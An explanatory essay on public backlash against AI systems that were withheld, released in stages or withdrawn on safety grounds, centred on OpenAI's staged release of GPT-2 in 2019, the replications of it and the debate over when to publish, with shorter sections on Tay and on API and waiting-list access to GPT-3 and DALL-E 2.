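# Backlash against AI releases withheld, staged or withdrawn on safety grounds

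## What withholding, staging and withdrawing a release mean

Since 2019, several AI developers have cited safety as their reason for withholding a system, releasing it in stages or withdrawing it after release. These decisions tend to draw a backlash. Researchers object that they cannot study the system, would-be users object that they cannot use it, and sceptics doubt that the danger exists. OpenAI faced such a backlash in 2019 over GPT-2, a text-writing model that it released in four stages. The argument was still going on in September 2026, when OpenAI halted the launch of a new model.

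In a *withheld release*, the developer has announced a system, or outsiders know it exists, but the public cannot use it. In a *staged release*, the public gets the system in steps (smaller versions before larger ones, one feature before another, or one group of users before the next), with time between steps to study what happens. In a *withdrawal*, the developer takes down a system or feature that was already open to the public, temporarily or permanently. Any of these can be combined with *restricted access*, in which only users chosen by the developer can use the system, usually by sending requests to the developer's servers.

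The categories overlap. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) places systems from 2018 to 2022 on a scale with six levels: fully closed, staged release, use on a page that the developer hosts, use through a programming interface (an API, which lets other software send requests), downloadable models, and fully open systems, whose training data are also public. Each move towards the open end makes outside study easier and misuse harder to control. Some people also use "staged" to mean moving along this whole scale. An interviewee in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) described publishing the research papers first, then an API, and finally the model itself.

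### What a developer can take back

In practice, a trained model is a large file of numbers called weights. While the file stays on the developer's servers, the developer can change the terms of use at any time. According to *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), the developer can also block certain users, cap the number of answers per hour, filter the output, forbid a type of use, or shut the model down. The paper adds that a developer can hardly enforce any of these measures on a model whose weights are public.

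*Open weights* means that anyone may download the model and run it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the Chinese organisations Concordia AI and Z.AI, describes such a release as one-directional, because a company can open a closed model later but cannot reverse that decision. After the release, the company no longer sees who uses the model or for what, outsiders can retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and a corrected version helps only where other developers choose to install it. A developer that releases weights in stages can therefore stop between stages, but it cannot undo a stage it has completed.

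*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) distinguishes software released as information, which people can copy and pass on, from software offered as a tool, which people can use without holding a copy. Developers cannot recall information once they have released it, and releasing only part of it works badly. The paper's example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot that often produced offensive text. Microsoft published the model but left out the last piece of code needed to generate text. Users could not run the chatbot without that code, but those who found a substitute online had full use of it.

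The effect of withholding a system does not last for ever either. It ends with *replication*, when another team builds a system of similar ability, so the time a developer gains by waiting depends largely on its rivals. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) puts the lag between closed models and open-weight ones at only a few months. In OpenAI's own tests before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, the model scored just 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on practical knowledge relevant to biological risks, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026).

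### Two customs from before 2019

Openness was the trend in machine learning until GPT-2, according to Solaiman's timeline. Shevlane notes that research groups, including those inside large companies, commonly posted their trained models on the code-sharing site GitHub. This let other groups repeat a result and build on it, and some research into how a model works internally requires its weights. A laboratory that kept its model to itself went against what its colleagues expected, whatever reason it gave.

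In computer security, someone who finds a flaw in a program customarily tells its maker first, allows time for a repair, and then tells the public. People long called this "responsible disclosure", and OpenAI borrowed the phrase for GPT-2. CERT/CC's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, a guide from an American centre that mediates between finders and makers, avoids the word "responsible". Makers call it irresponsible to publish before a repair exists, while finders call it irresponsible to repair slowly, and according to the guide there is no agreed definition to settle the dispute.

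Security researchers who delay publishing a flaw normally set an end date. Under its *90+30 policy*, Google's Project Zero team gave software makers 90 days to fix a flaw, then published the details even if no fix was ready. Staged AI releases have no customary length, as Solaiman points out, so outsiders cannot say when a developer is overdue.

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) thought the comparison with security was weak. They observed that both sides of the GPT-2 dispute had taken their arguments from that field. Supporters of publication said that attackers would build their own model anyway, that defenders needed something to study, and that secrecy was no protection. The team behind Grover, a University of Washington model built to write fake news so that researchers could learn to detect it, reasoned the same way. It published the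 code at once, but for some months it gave the larger weights only to researchers who requested them.

These arguments work for software because its maker can often write a fix within weeks and send it out automatically. Many misuses of AI instead exploit social habits. Shevlane and Dafoe cite criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone, exploiting the fact that people recognise one another by voice, which no patch can change. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research does more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They did not weigh the other benefits of open science, so their conclusion alone cannot show that a developer was right to withhold a release.

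AI has begun to shorten how long security researchers wait before disclosing flaws. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced that Project Zero would cut its deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. Language models help attackers find the same flaws and, once a repair is released, work out almost at once what it fixed. On similar grounds, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortened the company's window from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. Keeping a flaw secret is less useful when someone else will soon find it, as is keeping a model secret when someone else will soon build a similar one.

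### Tay, March 2016

The best-known withdrawal before GPT-2 was over offensive messages and had little to do with dangerous knowledge. On 23 March 2016 Microsoft put a chatbot named Tay on Twitter. It imitated a young American woman and learned from the people who wrote to it. Within hours it was posting racist and sexist messages. It denied the Holocaust and abused a prominent female game developer, as Ingram (2016) reported in *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*. The change took less than 24 hours, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft apologizes for its AI chatbot turned racist tweet machine* (2016), and Microsoft promptly shut the bot down.

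Microsoft first blamed Tay's users. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* quotes a spokesperson on a "coordinated effort" to abuse the bot's commenting skills. On the Friday, Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft's research arm, apologised. The company promised to bring Tay back only when it could better anticipate malicious intent. But a hosted system is evidently as easy to switch on as off, and Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)* records that Microsoft put the bot back online by accident during a test on 30 March. Tay posted about drugs, and Microsoft had to shut it down again.

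Tay also shows how loosely the word "safety" is used. "On safety grounds" is always the developer's description. Tay was offensive, and it harmed the people it insulted and Microsoft's reputation. Meta took down Galactica in 2022, and Google took down Gemini's image feature in 2024, because of inaccurate or biased output. The worry about the models of 2026 is closer to a fear that they would help someone attack a power grid, which nobody feared from Galactica or Gemini's image feature. Developers have some reason to cite safety, because it sounds better than saying that a product did not work.

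### Judging from outside

When a developer withholds a system, outsiders cannot see most of the evidence for its danger. Only the developer can study a fully closed model, as Solaiman says, and it may publish only flattering samples. For example, an image generator's announcement that shows only animals and human silhouettes gives little idea of how the system depicts people. The fullest account is often the system card, a document in which the developer reports its own tests, the risks it found and its safeguards. Outside evaluators, such as the UK AI Security Institute or the American organisation METR, can test a model before its release, but usually only if the developer gives them access.

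Even people who approve of a decision to halt a release may lack the information to judge the risk. When OpenAI halted its launch in September 2026, the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* collected comments from British academics. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, thought the company was right and compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, but added that the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez of Oxford also welcomed the halt, but wanted independent oversight because he thought such choices should not rest on a company's voluntary process alone. By late November, the uncertainty extended to models that hardly anyone outside the companies had seen. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported alarm among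 staff at both companies.

If a developer holds a model back and no harm follows, that is weak evidence about whether the decision was right, because defenders can credit the restraint and critics can say there was never any danger. Better evidence comes when the developer later releases the model, or a rival builds one like it, and people can see what happens. A developer can make its decision easier to judge by setting a *capability threshold* in advance, a level of dangerous ability at which it must add safeguards or hold the model back. Outsiders can then at least compare the decision with the rule, though they may have to trust the measurement.

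### Three hostile readings

Critics have so little information that they have to guess at motives. The *hype charge* is the claim that a developer calls its system dangerous in order to make it look powerful. Liu (2026), in *模型太强而不敢发布* ("Too strong to release"), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that part of the public took the warnings of November 2026 as more boastful marketing. The complaint was already familiar in computer security. CERT/CC's *Hype, Marketing, and Unwanted Attention* discusses named flaws such as Heartbleed and observes that a name does not make a flaw technically more dangerous. Media attention is often out of proportion to a flaw's severity, sometimes because the finder is good at marketing. But Heartbleed was both serious and well publicized, so showing that a developer profits from a warning does not show that the warning is false.

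Critics who accuse a developer of incompetence accept that the fault is real and blame the developer for it. On this view, Microsoft deserved no credit for withdrawing Tay, because anyone familiar with Twitter could have foreseen what users would do. This accusation is hard to reconcile with the accusation of hype, which assumes that the danger is exaggerated, though some critics have made both against the same company.

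Other critics accept the danger but object to developers deciding who can use their systems. A company that chooses its users also chooses who benefits from a powerful tool, and Solaiman treats this concentration of power as one of the most prominent arguments for opening systems up. These companies are rich and mostly Western, but their decisions affect people all over the world. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules of access, so restriction need not leave power with the developer. He also argues that publishing a model lets each person use it but gives them no say in how others use it, which may benefit those who are already powerful, since an employee, for example, cannot use an AI surveillance system on the boss.

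I think people who argue for openness too easily forget the second reply, but the first describes a possibility more than something that already exists.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) observes that developers still decide on staged, structured and gated access to their own products, and proposes that regulators run the access tiers instead.

### What restraint can cost

A developer that withholds, stages or withdraws a release can lose reputation, revenue or share value, users, staff, and its lead over rivals. O'Brien and colleagues describe how this happens when a company withdraws a model already in use. Applications that other firms have built on the model break, which damages the company's reputation. Income stops during the outage, and some customers switch permanently to a competitor. If the company did not reserve the right to withdraw the model in its contracts,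 customers may have a legal claim. A less cautious rival keeps selling and may gain from the withdrawal until it has an accident of its own.

A company that withholds a model before it goes on sale has no existing customers of that model to lose, so it mainly gives up income and some of its lead over competitors. The loss is also harder to measure, since nobody knows what the model would have earned. Staff can leave because the company is holding back or because it is not holding back enough. These losses also help in judging whether the company is sincere, because restraint can serve as a costly signal, an action whose losses an insincere company would not find worth accepting.

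Famous disputes are poor evidence of how often withholding, staging or withdrawing a release provokes backlash. DialoGPT's missing code drew little reaction. DeepMind announced its language model Gopher and kept it closed, and Solaiman's timeline shows a sharp rise after 2021 in the number of systems that companies, most often Google and DeepMind, built and kept closed. Few of those decisions became famous. Some systems are known only to a small group within the company, so nobody else can object to their being withheld.

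## GPT-2, 2019: a model released in four stages

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, then a small non-profit laboratory in San Francisco, announced a language model called GPT-2 and declined to publish the full version. OpenAI had trained the model to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. Such a model can also extend a user's opening to a page or more by repeatedly adding a likely next word based on the text so far.

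GPT-2 had much the same design as OpenAI's earlier model, GPT, but was more than ten times as large. It had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model's weights. For the best-known sample, OpenAI gave it an opening about scientists who find English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. The model continued in the style of a news report, inventing a Dr Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz and giving the unicorns four horns. According to OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the model produced reasonable text in about half of its attempts on familiar subjects such as Brexit. It did worse on technical subjects, and it sometimes described fires burning under water.

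### "Too dangerous to release"

OpenAI cited "concerns about malicious applications of the technology" when it withheld the larger GPT-2 models, the training data and the training code. It warned that people might use such a model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or mass-produce spam and abusive posts. It published a technical paper, the code for generating text, and a version with less than a tenth of the full model's parameters.

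OpenAI called its decision to withhold the full model an experiment, wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today", and admitted that other groups could build the same model. It hoped that fewer groups would do so at first, and that researchers would use the time to discuss when to publish risky work. It promised to revisit the question in six months.

Little of this caution appeared in the headlines. Hugh Zhang, in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), described a flurry of media coverage about AI research becoming "too dangerous to release". OpenAI's announcement did not contain that phrase; it argued that people might misuse GPT-2 and that the field needed practice in handling such models. The headlines' claim that GPT-2 itself was dangerous was stronger and much easier to refute.

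OpenAI contributed to the coverage by letting journalists try the full model. Lowe, a doctoral student at McGill University and former OpenAI intern, largely defended the laboratory in *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), but he called some of the resulting headlines and articles "quite apocalyptic".

### How OpenAI reached the decision

*The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford dissertation based on 42 interviews with AI researchers, reconstructs what happened inside OpenAI. Staff had been trying out GPT-2 during 2018. A senior member, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, remembered asking people whether they should worry about "deep fakes for text" and getting confused answers. Some told him not to release the model before the American midterm elections that November. Around the turn of the year, he used it in an airport to generate false news stories about Theresa May and Brexit, and about Miley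 Cyrus shoplifting. He shared samples with his colleagues, who grew more alarmed.

Fear of misuse was only part of the reason for withholding the model. Cameron told Shevlane that it was also "a symbolic thing", and a second member of staff agreed that there was some symbolism in it. They expected models to improve quickly and thought researchers would need different publishing habits within about five years. They believed the field would not be ready unless it began to change its habits while the matter still looked like a joke. Cameron and others also wanted to shape the discussion before Google did, which affected the timing. In January 2019, Google researchers had published a blog post on a related model that listed "generating realistic, long articles" among its exciting uses.

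These recollections make the charge of hype harder to settle. OpenAI's staff say they did want attention, but for the question of how to publish. They also expected a bad reception, and Cameron said they "weren't naive" about it. But they were speaking after the event and had a reputation to protect, and a wish to influence a debate is hard to separate from a wish to be prominent in it.

### The objections

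The day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) that most academics who work on language had reacted with hostility. He reported that they saw the model as nothing special and thought OpenAI could only be withholding it to generate hype.

Almost everyone accepted that GPT-2 had no new algorithm, including Lowe and Howard, who defended the importance of the result. People disagreed about how much the extra size had achieved, and the answer depended on the test. Researchers score language models by perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. On a standard set of Wikipedia articles, GPT-2 scored 17.48, and the previous record was 18.3. One researcher, whose tweet Shevlane quotes, joked that a perplexity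 0.8 lower than the previous best had made the model dangerous. On LAMBADA, a test in which guessing the last word of a passage requires reading the whole passage, GPT-2 scored 8.6. The previous record was 99, and people score between 1 and 2. LAMBADA seems the more relevant test because the stated worry was long, coherent text, and GPT-2's improvement on it was much larger than the one the researcher joked about.

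Zhang's better technical complaint was that OpenAI had not compared GPT-2 with other published models, such as Google's BERT, after further training on tasks like summarising or translating. Readers therefore could not tell whether it was superior in general. He also thought the unicorn story was a flattering choice, because nonsense is hard to notice in a story about talking unicorns. He thought none of the samples was good enough for a malicious user to use immediately.

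Outsiders could not check such points. Zhang accepted that people would believe OpenAI's results, but argued that they would do so only because of its record of publishing code, and that less honest laboratories could hide behind the same excuse. The journalists' access made this worse, because a reporter could experiment with the full model in February while a university researcher had only the smallest one. Shevlane found that many researchers objected to their exclusion because they considered themselves best placed to study the risks. OpenAI put preventing the model's spread ahead of research access when the two conflicted.

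Lowe set out the publicity theory in its most detailed form before answering it. According to the theory, news outlets like stories in which AI is dangerous, and a laboratory that withholds a model invites such stories, becomes better known, and makes its safety work look more valuable. As a non-profit, OpenAI could also expect publicity to bring donations. Lowe added that the word "Open" in OpenAI's name and its connection with Elon Musk provoked particular hostility, though as far as he knew Musk had already left the board. His answer to the theory was candid but not very strong. He wrote that outsiders could not know OpenAI's motive, and that he believed the stated one because he knew many of the people involved.

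Shevlane adds that the charge came so readily partly because academic researchers already resented industrial laboratories for getting more than their share of citations through better marketing. A powerful new ability brings its makers scientific credit and also creates risk, so a laboratory can hardly announce the risk without seeming to claim the credit. He also notes that AI research advances by small steps, which makes it hard to say which paper has crossed a line. Researchers would have been about as suspicious of a sincere warning, so their suspicion is poor evidence that this one was insincere.

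Zhang's objection to the policy applied regardless of motive. He divided hazardous technologies into *destructive* ones, such as nuclear weapons, and *deceptive* ones, such as faked photographs. He argued that governments must restrict access to destructive technologies because knowing about a bomb does not protect anyone from it, but that a deception loses much of its force once people know it is possible. He said Stalin could erase his enemies from photographs because few people knew photographs could be altered, while Photoshop has done society little damage because everybody has heard of it. Zhang expected the same of text generators once people knew about them. He accepted that a short delay might help even with a deceptive technology, but in that case he wanted OpenAI to commit to a date.

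### The case for waiting

The Gradient also published a reply, Eric Zelikman's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (2019). Zelikman was less worried about individual false stories than about *astroturfing*, the faking of popular support. Somebody had flooded the American communications regulator with false comments against net neutrality, which were detected because their wording was nearly identical. Writing varied comments by hand is slow and expensive. A model like GPT-2 could produce any number of them at once, and short comments do not need the coherence that GPT-2 lacked.

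He doubted that the example of Photoshop applied to text, because people use photographs mostly to support what they say and use language to say it. If readers can no longer trust that a person wrote a comment, websites might require proof of identity, which would end anonymity, or readers might listen only to people they already trust, which would divide them into closed circles. In 2020 Shevlane and Dafoe similarly argued that simply warning the public burdens readers with constant suspicion and may lead them to distrust true information as well.

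Zelikman did not think the delay would last. He expected a copy to be online within a few months and conceded that the governments and large companies with the most to gain from the model could build their own. He valued the decision mainly as low-stakes practice before a more serious case came along, and as a way to press lawmakers to act.

Howard took both sides' arguments about equally seriously. He estimated the cost of copying GPT-2 from OpenAI's disclosure that the earlier GPT had needed eight graphics processors for a month. GPT-2 had ten times the parameters, so he assumed 80 processors for the same time. Renting ten servers at $7.34 an hour each would cost about $50,000 for the month, and he doubled that to allow for trial and error. A group willing to wait ten months could buy eight processors and do the job for around $20,000.

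Howard concluded from this that another organisation would probably need at least a couple of months to catch up, which gave everyone time to prepare. He compared release without warning to a *zero-day*, an attack through a software flaw that defenders have had no time to fix, and did not want AI researchers to treat zero-days as acceptable. However, he also concluded that a foreign government trying to swing an election could easily spend $100,000, while many of the small groups that might build defences could not. He wrote "Frankly, I don't know" about whether OpenAI should release the model.

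### Four sizes in nine months

In February OpenAI had promised only to discuss its policy again. In May it updated the announcement, naming the policy "staged release", and published the second model. The remaining two followed in August and November. OpenAI first reported the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters and later corrected the counts, so both sets of figures appear in accounts of the episode.

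| Month in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI published with the model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Technical paper and code for producing text |
| May | 355 million | Large sets of sample output from all four sizes, and a first study of how to detect it |
| August | 774 million | Report on the release, and a standard agreement for sharing models privately |
| November | 1.5 billion | A detector, and a document describing the model's limits and biases |

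From May, OpenAI also shared the two largest models privately with selected partners. By August, four research organisations were studying the full version: Cornell University, the University of Oregon, the University of Texas at Austin, and a centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies. This partly addressed the complaint about access, but only for researchers OpenAI had chosen.

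In the Cornell researchers' first results, which OpenAI summarised in August, 72% of one group of readers judged articles written with GPT-2 to be credible, compared with 83% for genuine *New York Times* articles. A person had picked some of the samples from a larger number to imitate a real disinformation campaign. The figure therefore measures the credibility of text produced by GPT-2 with a human editor, which is the realistic threat, rather than by GPT-2 alone. The result made OpenAI more cautious about releasing language models.

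In a later Cornell survey, readers gave text from the 355-million-parameter model an average credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million model and 6.91 for the full model. Credibility rose with size, but the last increase was so small that in November OpenAI was more inclined to release the full model.

That reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but it shows a weakness in releasing by size, because OpenAI had itself published the baseline model. If a laboratory judges each stage only by how much it adds to the last, it can end up releasing, in small steps, a model it would have refused to release all at once. In this case, the larger rise in credibility came with the August release, which OpenAI made while its partners' research was still preliminary.

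The work on detection was discouraging. OpenAI trained a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, to distinguish the full model's output from the web pages used to train GPT-2. It caught about 95% of the model's output, which is far too low for automatic use. Suppose that 10,000 of a million comments on a website are machine-written, and that a detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It flags 9,500 of the machine-written comments but also 49,500 real ones, so about five in six of the comments it flags are real. OpenAI estimated in August that a working system would need to be right between 99.9% and 99.99% of the time. Text from larger models was harder to detect, and anyone could make detection harder still by training GPT-2 further on other text or by changing how it chose words.

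OpenAI said one reason for releasing the last model was to improve detection, because detectors get better when they are trained on a larger model's output. Critics had made a similar argument in February for releasing it at once. OpenAI also published its detector, and admitted that this would help people evade it.

To test whether extremists could adapt the model, the Middlebury researchers fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 on the writings of four ideologies (white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism) and generated propaganda for each. The experiment showed that misuse was possible, but not that anyone outside the laboratory had tried it.

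OpenAI looked for actual misuse by monitoring how people discussed and used the public models. It found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, written instructions or actual cases, and said in November that it had "seen no strong evidence of misuse so far". It acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat, and it thought misuse would be more likely once text generators became more reliable. OpenAI also could not see what people did with their downloaded copies, and its search mostly covered the smaller models because the full one was not public for most of the period.

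### Two replications

While OpenAI was studying its model, other people were building their own. In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had trained a model the same size as the full GPT-2 and would publish it on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy (2019) estimated that he had spent around 200 hours on the project, mostly in April and May, and between €600 and €800 of his own money. Google provided the expensive part, about a week on a large cluster of its AI chips, for free under a programme for researchers. Leahy had never worked with those chips or this type of model before.

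He defended his plan in an essay of some 11,000 words and invited people to change his mind. *The Hacker Learns to Trust* (2019), a LessWrong forum post that quotes at length from Leahy's second essay of the same name, records what followed. Three OpenAI employees, Jack Clark, Alec Radford and Jeff Wu, talked with him for about an hour. Leahy found them open and respectful, but it was Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group concerned with the long-term dangers of AI, who changed his mind. Leahy still stood by most of what he had written about GPT-2, but he now thought that somebody would one day build a truly dangerous model, and that researchers needed to be used to respecting one another's safety concerns before then, even those that turned out to be mistaken.

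By that time Leahy had learned that his copy was poor. His *Addendum* gave scores calculated with OpenAI's help. On LAMBADA, his model had a perplexity of 109.47, compared with GPT-2's 8.63, and did worse than even the record GPT-2 had broken. He doubted that it was as dangerous as even the smallest version OpenAI had released. He thought he knew what had gone wrong and how to fix it, but he didn't do so. A commenter on LessWrong called his restraint purely symbolic, since so weak a model posed no real risk, but thought the model might still have been useful to people without corporate backing. Leahy worried that it might save someone else computing time in building a better one.

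The successful public copy came in August, after OpenAI had released its third model. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University with no experience of language modelling, published a model with 1.5 billion parameters. *OpenGPT-2* (Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) reported that their model performed about as well as OpenAI's on most of the text collections they tried. It put the cost at about $50,000 of rented computing, close to Howard's estimate of the cost before trial and error, but did not say how long the training took. Google had again supplied the computing free. The students had asked OpenAI's researchers several times for missing details without getting them.

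They gave two reasons for publishing. The first was that if two beginners could do this, many other interested people could too, so OpenAI's delay was not keeping the model from anyone determined to have it. The second was that defenders needed large language models because they were the best available way to detect text generated by other such models.

The Brown model proved that a laboratory could not keep something like GPT-2 to itself for long, but the delay may still have achieved something. Six months passed between the announcement and the first public copy of full size, longer than the couple of months that Howard had allowed as a minimum. The students also built on OpenAI's paper, a text-encoding tool that OpenAI had published with its small models, and the code of Grover, the University of Washington's fake-news generator, whose settings they hardly needed to change. Leahy's result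 shows that the right hardware and a published paper may not be enough. A determined government would have managed to copy the model, but a spammer with a few hundred dollars and no contacts at Google might well have failed.

Before the Brown release, the delay had also depended on other groups that could have ended it by publishing their own models. In August OpenAI reported that it had spoken to more than five groups who had replicated GPT-2, none of which had published a full-size model. Their restraint is some evidence that researchers were willing to cooperate, but such cooperation lasts only until one group disagrees. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this problem the *unilateralist's curse*. When any one of many people can act alone, the person who most underestimates the danger decides for everybody.

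After August, withholding the full model protected very little because a comparable one was already online. OpenAI still waited until November to release it. It said it kept to the plan so that other developers would have an example of a complete staged release.

### The argument over when to publish

Several other groups copied the method. Hugging Face, a company that distributes language software, decided not to release the large version of a conversational system based on GPT-2. The Israeli company AI21 Labs released only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator and pointed out that this matched the public versions of GPT-2 and Grover. The Partnership on AI, an association of companies and research bodies, hosted a dinner with OpenAI about publication and later began a joint project on the subject. Lowe had asked for something similar in February. He thought Twitter was a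 bad place for the discussion and wanted a workshop at a major conference, along with a checklist for researchers to complete before releasing their work.

Other developers took the dispute as a reason to publish. Salesforce released a large text generator named CTRL in September 2019, in full and at once. Its chief scientist, Richard Socher, had criticised OpenAI in February, saying that such models were not dangerous. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that when he justified releasing CTRL, he accepted that they were dangerous and argued that this made it more important for researchers to have them. Either belief may be reasonable, but it is hard to see what fact about the model could have led him to withhold it.

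Shevlane and Dafoe tried to replace this sort of argument with a list of questions. They ask whether potential attackers would have obtained the research anyway, and whether those attackers are able to use it. They also ask whether defenders already know what the research would tell them, how many more people would work on a remedy after publication, whether any remedy exists, and how hard it would be to spread. Publication helps attackers most when they are skilled enough to apply the research but not to produce it, a range of ability that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone".

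Different parts of a release help different people. An original idea is most useful to experts who were already close to it. Code helps people with less skill, since experts can often write their own from the paper. Trained weights help people who lack the money to train a model.

Critics were right that withholding GPT-2's weights would not stop a rich state with its own AI researchers, but that state is outside the Goldilocks zone. OpenAI's policy could affect only poorer and less skilled attackers, and Shevlane and Dafoe argue that all potential wrongdoers count, not just the most capable. The Brown students showed that the zone was smaller than OpenAI may have hoped, at least for anyone who could get free computing. The critics' picture of defenders does not quite fit either. The main defender against false posts on social media is a company such as Facebook, which employs many AI researchers.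 It would probably have worked out the relevant ideas itself and so would learn little from publication.

The Grover team found that generated articles are harder to detect if an attacker first runs them through a detector and keeps only those that pass. The detector recovers if its makers can train it on many of those articles. On this point, access to a generator helps defenders, though attackers also benefit if the detector is public.

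The most contestable item in the framework concerns replication. Researchers often argue that publishing does no harm because another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude that consideration. If everyone reasons this way, everyone publishes, and the prediction comes true because people believed it. They suggest that researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to adopt. OpenAI did not follow this rule in May, when it listed the likelihood and timing of replication among its reasons for releasing the 355-million-parameter model. Its choice is understandable, since one laboratory cannot decide for the field, and withholding a model does no further good once it is public elsewhere.

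### Was the fear false?

GPT-2 later became a standard example of a false alarm. Critics argue that OpenAI warned of a danger, eventually released the model, and nothing much happened. They brought it up again in April 2026, when Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations.

This is partly right. None of the evidence from 2019 shows a serious harm from GPT-2, and the model now looks very weak. Willison (2026) quotes the programmer Andrej Karpathy, who in January 2026 trained a model at least as capable in about three hours for $73, compared with his estimate of $43,000 for the original. Anyone who had predicted a catastrophe from this particular model would have been wrong.

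But the harmless outcome followed a delay. By November, readers had heard about machine-written text for nine months, researchers had built detectors, and a similar model had been public since August. Releasing the full model in February, before any of this, may well have been just as harmless. The model's incoherence, the need to select its output by hand, and the lack of known misuse after the Brown students published their model all suggest this. The evidence supports the view that an immediate release would probably have been harmless more than the view that the delay prevented harm, but it cannot establish either. OpenAI itself never claimed to be certain that the model was dangerous.

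The forecast about text generators in general has held up better than the fear about GPT-2. OpenAI had expected misuse to become more likely as the text improved, and later models were misused in roughly the way it had described in 2019. In May 2024 the company announced that it had stopped five covert influence operations, originating in Russia, China, Iran and Israel, that had used its models for tasks such as writing comments and articles. It also reported that the operations did not appear to have gained much of an audience by using the models.

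Jack Clark, who helped write the original announcement and later moved to Anthropic, has been more critical of the decision than some of its defenders. In *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024), he called himself and his colleagues "wild-eyed technologists" who had made "some very confident claims". The 2019 wording was hedged, though many people heard it as confident. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes Clark's main criticism, which compares forecasts of AI risk to financial trading, where an investor can be right about what will happen and still lose money by being wrong about when. Clark thought this weakness became a serious problem when people used imagined future risks to justify policy in the present. He had been an early supporter of regulating the training of large models, but now warned that governments seldom give back powers. He still supported one recommendation from 2019,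 that governments should systematically monitor AI's abilities and effects.

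## Image generators behind waiting lists, 2020 to 2022

OpenAI had released GPT-2's weights in stages, but it withheld those of its successor, GPT-3, a much more capable text generator. From 11 June 2020, it let people apply to use GPT-3 on its servers through an API.

OpenAI therefore kept the control it had given up at each stage of GPT-2's release. It admitted only approved customers and reviewed each product before launch, asking who would use it, how risky it was and what its maker would do about misuse (OpenAI, 2020). It was most wary of products that let anyone produce large amounts of text on any subject. It promised to cut off customers who used the model for harassment, spam or astroturfing, or whose own safeguards were too weak.

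A developer can also monitor what each user of a hosted model asks for, as Solaiman points out, but the control is imperfect. Customers can share passwords or screens, and outsiders used testing software from EleutherAI, a research collective, to work out the sizes of the GPT-3 models behind the API.

### A precaution that made money

The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) opened by noting that OpenAI had once withheld its text generator for fear of misuse and now wanted to sell the technology. TechTalks saw clear signs that OpenAI was becoming a product company, and noted that Microsoft had just built a supercomputer exclusively for it. On 22 September, OpenAI (2020) announced that it was licensing GPT-3 to Microsoft for Microsoft's own products.

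OpenAI gave three reasons for offering GPT-3 through an API instead of publishing the model. The first was that sales would pay for its research. The second was that few organisations could afford to run such a large model themselves, so an API would help smaller businesses. The third was the risk of misuse, since OpenAI could not predict what people would do with GPT-3 and could not adjust access to a model it had already published.

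OpenAI may have been sincere about all three reasons. But it could charge for GPT-3 largely because nobody could download it for free, whereas withholding GPT-2 had brought in no customers. A developer might have chosen an API only to earn revenue or only to prevent misuse, so the choice reveals little about OpenAI's motive.

By September 2020, OpenAI had tens of thousands of applicants for its academic programme and was admitting only a few at first, while companies such as Reddit and Quizlet were already testing the GPT-3 API. A press report collected by the AI Incident Database describes scholars testing GPT-3 for bias while some businesses could already use it commercially. Sandhini Agarwal, a policy researcher at OpenAI, told the reporter that perhaps this should change for future models.

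### DALL-E 2 and its waiting list

In 2022 OpenAI applied the same approach to DALL-E 2, which produces images from written descriptions. DALL-E 2 is a *diffusion model*, which is trained to remove noise that has been added to images. To make a new picture, it starts from noise and removes it step by step, guided by the description.

Fortune (2022) reported OpenAI's announcement of DALL·E 2 on 6 April. OpenAI first gave access to 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users, and put everyone else on a waiting list. Jang (2022) wrote in *DALL·E 2 research preview update* on 18 May that users had made over 3 million images and that OpenAI would admit up to 1,000 people a week. OpenAI's systems had flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images that users downloaded or shared publicly, and human reviewers confirmed about 30% of those as violations. Even if users had downloaded every image, that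 would mean at most about 1,500 flags and 450 confirmed violations. But these were invited users who knew OpenAI was checking their work, so the figures are a poor guide to what the general public would have done.

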